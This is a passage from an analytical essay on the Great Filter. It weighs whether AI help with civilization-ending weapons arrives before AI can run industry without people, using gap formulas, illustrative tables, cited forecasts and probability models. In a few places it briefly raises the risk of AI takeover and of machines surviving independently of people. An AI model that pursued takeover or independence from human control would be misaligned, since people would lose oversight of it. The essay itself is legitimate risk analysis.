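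Suppose, with invented numbers, that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of destroying us and superintelligence a 20% chance. If nanotechnology comes first, our chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If superintelligence comes first and completely removes the danger from nanotechnology, our chance is 80%. The advantage disappears if superintelligence instead makes nanotechnology easier to misuse.

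The bundling claim is a problem for this strategy because, if it is true, the useful AI and the help with weapons arrive together. A developer couldn't build the industrial AI first and use it to prepare for the weapons unless it could keep the AI from everyone else in the meantime. It would be choosing who gets access and how to deploy the AI, rather than which capability to discover first.

The speed of AI development is also a choice. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which a civilization faces for as long as it stays in a dangerous situation, from step risks, which come with a particular transition. He thinks the state risks we face before advanced AI are low compared with the step risk of AI itself, which is a reason not to hurry. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarizes a reply by Kenzi Amodei, who thinks the Great Filter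 gives us reason to worry more about the dangers that come before AI.

If many people had these weapons, the chance that someone would have used one would grow with each year, which makes this a state risk. Building the machines faster would shorten the period of exposure, but it could also bring forward the risk that the machines themselves take over. Anyone who wants people to survive has to weigh both effects.

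### The gap in years

The length of the dangerous period comes from subtracting one date from another. Let W be the date when an AI first reaches weapon-level ability, meaning that it can give substantial help with a civilization-ending weapon, and let I be the date when an AI first becomes able to run industry. Many actors get the help at W plus the access lag, and industry really runs without people at I plus the deployment lag. Subtracting the first date from the second gives

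gap = (I − W) + deployment lag − access lag.

If the gap is positive, many actors have AI help with weapons for that many years while the machines still depend on people. If it's negative, the machines stop depending on people before many actors have that help.

If every AI able to run industry can also help with weapons, as the bundling claim holds, weapon-level ability can't come later than industry-level ability, so I − W is zero or more. The claim doesn't establish whether that difference is zero or thirty years. It also doesn't establish the length of the two lags, which depend on factories, money, secrecy and law.

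With I − W set to zero, the smallest value the bundling claim allows, three illustrative cases come out as follows.

| Case | Deployment lag | Access lag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast building, open models close behind | 5 years | 4 months | Weapons first by about 4.7 years |
| Slow building, open models close behind | 15 years | 4 months | Weapons first by about 14.7 years |
| Fast building, closely guarded AI | 5 years | 8 years | Machines first by 3 years |

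The four-month figure is Epoch AI's recent estimate for open-weight models. It comes from tests on a computer and might be far too short for industrial skills. For an access lag of eight years, the developer would have to prevent theft of its AI and stay ahead of its rivals for much longer than that estimate suggests is usual. But the third case shows that the machines can come first even if the bundling claim is completely true.

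The weapons can come first even if the claim is false. Suppose a developer builds an industrial AI without any knowledge of biology, but somebody else's model was good enough at biology five years earlier. I − W is then five years, the same as if one system had both abilities. The claim being false only means that I − W could be negative. If an AI could run industry ten years before any AI could help with the weapon, the first case's gap would change from 4.7 years to −5.3.

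The formula leaves out the time it takes to build a weapon after getting help. Soviet designers needed four years to copy the American bomb from a detailed description. An actor that slow would finish only about eight months before the machines could manage without people in the first case, and more than ten years before in the second. The gap therefore matters most for weapons that people can build quickly.

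### Forecasts of the deployment lag

Forecasters usually predict when self-sufficient AI will arrive rather than the deployment lag, which is the time between AI first becoming able to run industry and that arrival.

Cotra's estimates suggest a fairly short lag. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in Planned Obsolescence she estimates that AI will take roughly five years to completely surpass people at AI research. Subtracting one from the other leaves about five years for the physical building. She doesn't offer that subtraction as a forecast, and she expects companies to automate physical work at the same time, which would shorten the remaining work.

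Lee's median for self-sufficient AI is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never arrives at 10% or 20%. In her debate with Lee, Cotra mentions that he had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. If it did, and self-sufficient AI arrived at his 50-year median, the deployment lag would be about 40 years.

Lee also estimates that going from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots would take 10 to 20 years. The 15 years in the second case is the middle of that range. But by a working prototype he means one with a body comparable to a human's, which he thinks nobody is close to making. If AI becomes clever enough long before such a body exists, the deployment lag also includes the years spent inventing better bodies, so 15 years could be much too short.

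His main evidence is that physical machines have spread slowly even after they worked. About six years before the debate, he watched small wheeled robots deliver lunch on a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. He knows of no major breakthrough they needed, and suspects that repairs, maintenance and thin profits held them back. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but he expects replacing most human drivers to take years.

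These are fair examples of delay, but lunch delivery is not very profitable. AI companies already want more chips than manufacturers can supply, and Cotra expects that demand to pay for a great deal of automation in chip factories. If she is right that robots mainly lack intelligence, existing humanoid factories could produce useful workers as soon as better AI arrives.

### Why factories come after thinking

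Nearly everyone in this debate expects AI to do mental work before it can do all physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons. The mental tasks in a field such as AI research are less varied than the world's physical tasks. Documents and computer records show how people do these mental tasks, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect. Mental work on a computer also avoids many practical problems, such as parts that arrive late or don't fit.

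The time needed to manufacture robots adds to the delay. A company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI almost as soon as it has trained it, but would still need years to build millions of robots after designing a perfect one. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to double.

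Forethought expects people to keep doing physical work at first, with AI directing them. Better instructions might double the average worker's output, better management might triple a firm's, and office workers moving to manual jobs might double the physical workforce. Together, these changes would raise output about tenfold without any new robots. Robot factories that need no people would come next, followed by nanotechnology.

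This first stage would pay for the robots, but it would also lengthen the dangerous period. An economy with ten times the output would have far more machinery for making weapons, but it would still stop if the workers died. Companies might also have less reason to replace the last workers while directing people remained profitable.

The careers organization 80,000 Hours agrees that physical changes would take longer than changes in software. Its article *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback loops other than AI improving its own algorithms may take 5 to 20 years, not a few months. The deployment lags in the first two cases, 5 and 15 years, fall within that range.

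### Doubling every year

A deployment lag of five years depends on machines making more machines. It may sound impossibly short when most factories take one or two years to build, but Forethought and Binder both estimate that a fully automated industry could double in about a year.

Forethought reached its figure in two ways. In 2022, American manufacturers owned equipment and buildings worth about twice the value they added that year, so they would need about two years to produce as much again. Running factories day and night under AI control might cut this to a year or less. The second method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but including the cost of building new factories raises the estimate to one or two years. Cheap AI labour lowers it to about a year. Forethought calls the work rough.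 The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Estimating the deployment lag from the yearly figure can make it look too short or too long. Suppose there are 100,000 robots good enough for industrial work and an economy without people needs 100 million. That is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. At one doubling a year it takes ten years, which is the short end of Lee's range, and at the recent rate of one every six years it takes sixty.

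But the first robots don't have to make all the others, because people, car factories and ordinary machine tools can help. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder modelled how today's American economy would change if AI could do all its work. His model has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions by the eighth. It would reach 100 million after roughly six years, assuming factories ran around the clock.

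Energy would grow more slowly than robots. Today's economy makes relatively little machinery, so it would have to expand the industries that make machines before it could rapidly expand everything else. Energy is already a large part of the economy, and power plants need a lot of equipment. In Binder's model, energy production doubles in 2.4 years if all equipment runs around the clock, or 4.3 years if it keeps its present hours. Construction delays and ordinary levels of saving put the most plausible range at four to five years. The next doubling takes about half as long, because by then the economy has the right mix of factories.

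Slow construction adds less time than you might expect. In *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, the LessWrong version of his first instalment, Binder points out that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Robots working day and night might routinely build that quickly. Even if each new factory took a year to become useful and the economy saved only 30% of its output, energy production would double within seven years.

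A self-sufficient industry might be possible before the whole economy doubles. Binder also considers investors who divert some of the economy's output into a separate, fully automated operation that reinvests everything it makes. This operation matches the existing economy in about five years if they divert 13% of output each year, and in about twelve if they divert 0.1%. It takes only a little over twice as long with less than a hundredth of the investment because most of the growth comes from the machines themselves. A small self-sufficient core could exist some years before the operation reaches that size, provided it could make everything it used.

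All these calculations assume that AI can already do every job. They show how quickly factories could multiply, but not whether robots will soon be good enough to run them or whether anyone will choose to build at full speed. The introduction to the Effective Altruism Forum repost of Fin Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, similarly says that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. Lee's doubts are almost entirely about what Binder assumes.

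Binder argues that slow adoption would only delay the explosion, and that a ban would be very hard to keep because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than one that didn't. The delay still matters for the Great Filter, because a few extra years of regulation could double the gap in the first case, even if they made no difference to the eventual size of the economy.

The country that first develops human-level AI may not be the first to build autonomous industry. Davidson and MacAskill discuss in *When will AI transform the physical world?* whether an authoritarian state could be behind on the first and still lead on the second. The deployment lag ends once an industry anywhere in the world runs without people, so one government willing to build quickly could shorten it for the whole world.

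### Where the race ends

Machines that have only just reached adequacy would run down slowly without people. If a sixth of their chips wore out each year and they could replace only half of those, they would lose a twelfth of their chips each year and have about half left after eight years. They would eventually die out if nothing changed. But they might learn to make more chips within those eight years, so a catastrophe during that time wouldn't necessarily finish them.

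The race should end well before supremacy, when the machines can replace what they lose, including whatever the weapon destroys.

A biological weapon might kill everyone but leave every factory intact, so the race against such a weapon would end as soon as the machines could run without people. A nuclear war would destroy factories too, and losing the only plant that makes some essential part could stop all the others.

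Suppose an industry needs 100 kinds of plant, and a war destroys any particular plant with 90% probability, independently of the others. The industry survives only if at least one plant of each kind does. With *n* plants of each kind, the chance is

(1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>)<sup>100</sup>.

The chance of survival is about 0.06% with 25 plants of each kind, 60% with 50, and 99.7% with 100, so an industry that doubled every year would go from almost certain ruin to almost certain survival in two years. Real attackers would choose their targets, so an industry would need extra duplicates of the plants that are hardest to replace. Even so, the race against a nuclear arsenal probably ends only a few years after the race against a disease, if Binder's growth rates are right.

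The arsenals could also grow, which might make the race longer. Or the industry could spread to places missiles are unlikely to reach, such as the Moon. Anyone building there would face NASA's old problem of making the last few parts without help from Earth.

An AI could become able to outlast a catastrophe sooner if survivors worked for it. Lee's first guess was that an AI directing untrained people would need tens of millions of them. A disease that killed 90% of people would leave hundreds of millions. The survivors would be scattered and many might refuse to help, but the AI could perhaps direct enough of them to keep some power plants and factories running. A disease that killed 99.99% would leave far too few. An AI that still needed some human help could therefore survive many catastrophes and help the survivors rebuild.

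### Ten civilizations

One civilization could lose the race through bad luck, but the Great Filter has to stop almost all of them. It therefore matters a lot whether they all fail for the same reason.

Suppose ten civilizations develop AI and each has a 27% chance of permanently destroying itself in this race. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is

0.27<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.000002,

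or about two in a million. At least one of them would almost certainly get through.

Now suppose we don't know whether some common law of technology makes the race nearly impossible to win. There is a 20% chance that the law exists, in which case every civilization has a 95% chance of failing. There is an 80% chance that it doesn't, in which case each has only a 10% chance. For any one civilization, the average is the same as before:

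0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.27.

But the chance that all ten fail is now

0.2 × 0.95<sup>10</sup> + 0.8 × 0.1<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.12.

That is nearly 60,000 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the law exists. The risk to any one civilization is 27% in both situations, so a government worried about its own country might treat them alike, but an astronomer trying to explain an empty sky could not.

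The meaning of "necessarily" matters because the bundling claim can be part of such a law only if it is true of any feasible AI. A claim that held only for AI companies on Earth would explain nothing about the rest of the galaxy.

Some parts of the race are more likely than others to be the same everywhere. Nuclear physics is the same on every planet, so bomb material should be hard to make on all of them. Life on another planet may have a completely different biochemistry, so a disease able to kill nearly everyone might be much easier or harder to design. The deployment lag depends on a civilization's economy and the access lag on its politics, and there is no obvious reason for either lag to be the same everywhere.

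Even a 95% failure rate would be a weak filter if there were many civilizations. For an even chance that all of them fail, the failure rate would have to be about 93% with ten civilizations and about 99.93% with a thousand. If life is so rare that only a handful ever reach this stage, 95% could be enough, but then most of the Great Filter is whatever makes life rare.

We also can't infer from the empty sky whether the law exists, because the sky would look the same if no other civilization had got as far as building a radio. If we knew that ten civilizations had developed AI and then vanished, we could be practically certain that they had something in common, but we don't know of any.

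### From bundling to permanent collapse

A true bundling claim wouldn't by itself give any civilization a 95% chance of failure. The weapons also have to come first, somebody has to use them while the machines still need people, and the survivors must never recover. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened,

chance of failure = P(weapons first) × P(use during the gap) × P(no recovery).

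For the chance of failure to be 95%, each of the three probabilities multiplied to get it must be at least 95%, or about 98% if they are equal. The bundling claim concerns only whether the weapons come first, and even there it doesn't establish how long either lag is. With invented values of 90% for weapons first, 50% for use and 20% for no recovery, the chance of failure is only 9%, close to the 10% for civilizations without the common law.

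The chance of use depends on how long the gap lasts. The earlier example with 1,000 actors gave a yearly risk of 9.5%. At that rate, the probability that somebody would use a weapon is 37% during a gap of 4.7 years and 77% during one of 14.7 years, so use is more likely with Lee's slow robots than with Cotra's fast ones. To reach 95%, the yearly risk would have to be about 47% for the shorter gap or 18% for the longer one. A short race is therefore a poor filter unless a great many actors are trying or each has a much better chance.

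Several hostile governments have had nuclear weapons for decades without starting an all-out war, which is mildly reassuring. But people can only look back on such a record if civilization survived, so it may make the danger seem smaller than it was. It is also weak evidence about a weapon available to thousands of people whom nobody could threaten with retaliation.

A leading developer or government might also end the race early. Forethought thinks that a country ahead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage if industry grew fast enough. That country might use its advantage to stop everyone else from building weapons, which is one way out of Bostrom's semi-anarchic condition, though a frightening one. But its rivals might foresee this and attack before the advantage became decisive.

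Permanent collapse is the hardest of the three conditions to establish. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom separates disasters humanity can endure from terminal ones. He counts a conventional world war as endurable and says a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk. An all-out war between larger powers might be, but he considers its climate effects uncertain. Even a weapon terrible enough to dominate politics for a century could leave survivors able to rebuild.

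Survivors who rebuild might face the same weapon again. In Bostrom's story about easy nuclear bombs, the survivors either remember the discovery or repeat it when they return to physics, so the danger returns as soon as they recover the necessary industry. A recurring danger is a better argument for a lasting filter than a single catastrophe would be.

It still requires every recovery to end the same way. Suppose each one takes 10,000 years, so ten fit into 100,000 years, which is very little time by Hanson's standards. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of ending in collapse, the chance that all ten do is 0.6%. If each has a 95% chance, the chance that all ten collapse is 60%. Later attempts may also differ from the first. Binder estimates that people have extracted roughly half of all recoverable oil, so a civilization starting again would have less cheap fuel. But there is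 still plenty of coal, and the ruins would be full of refined metal.
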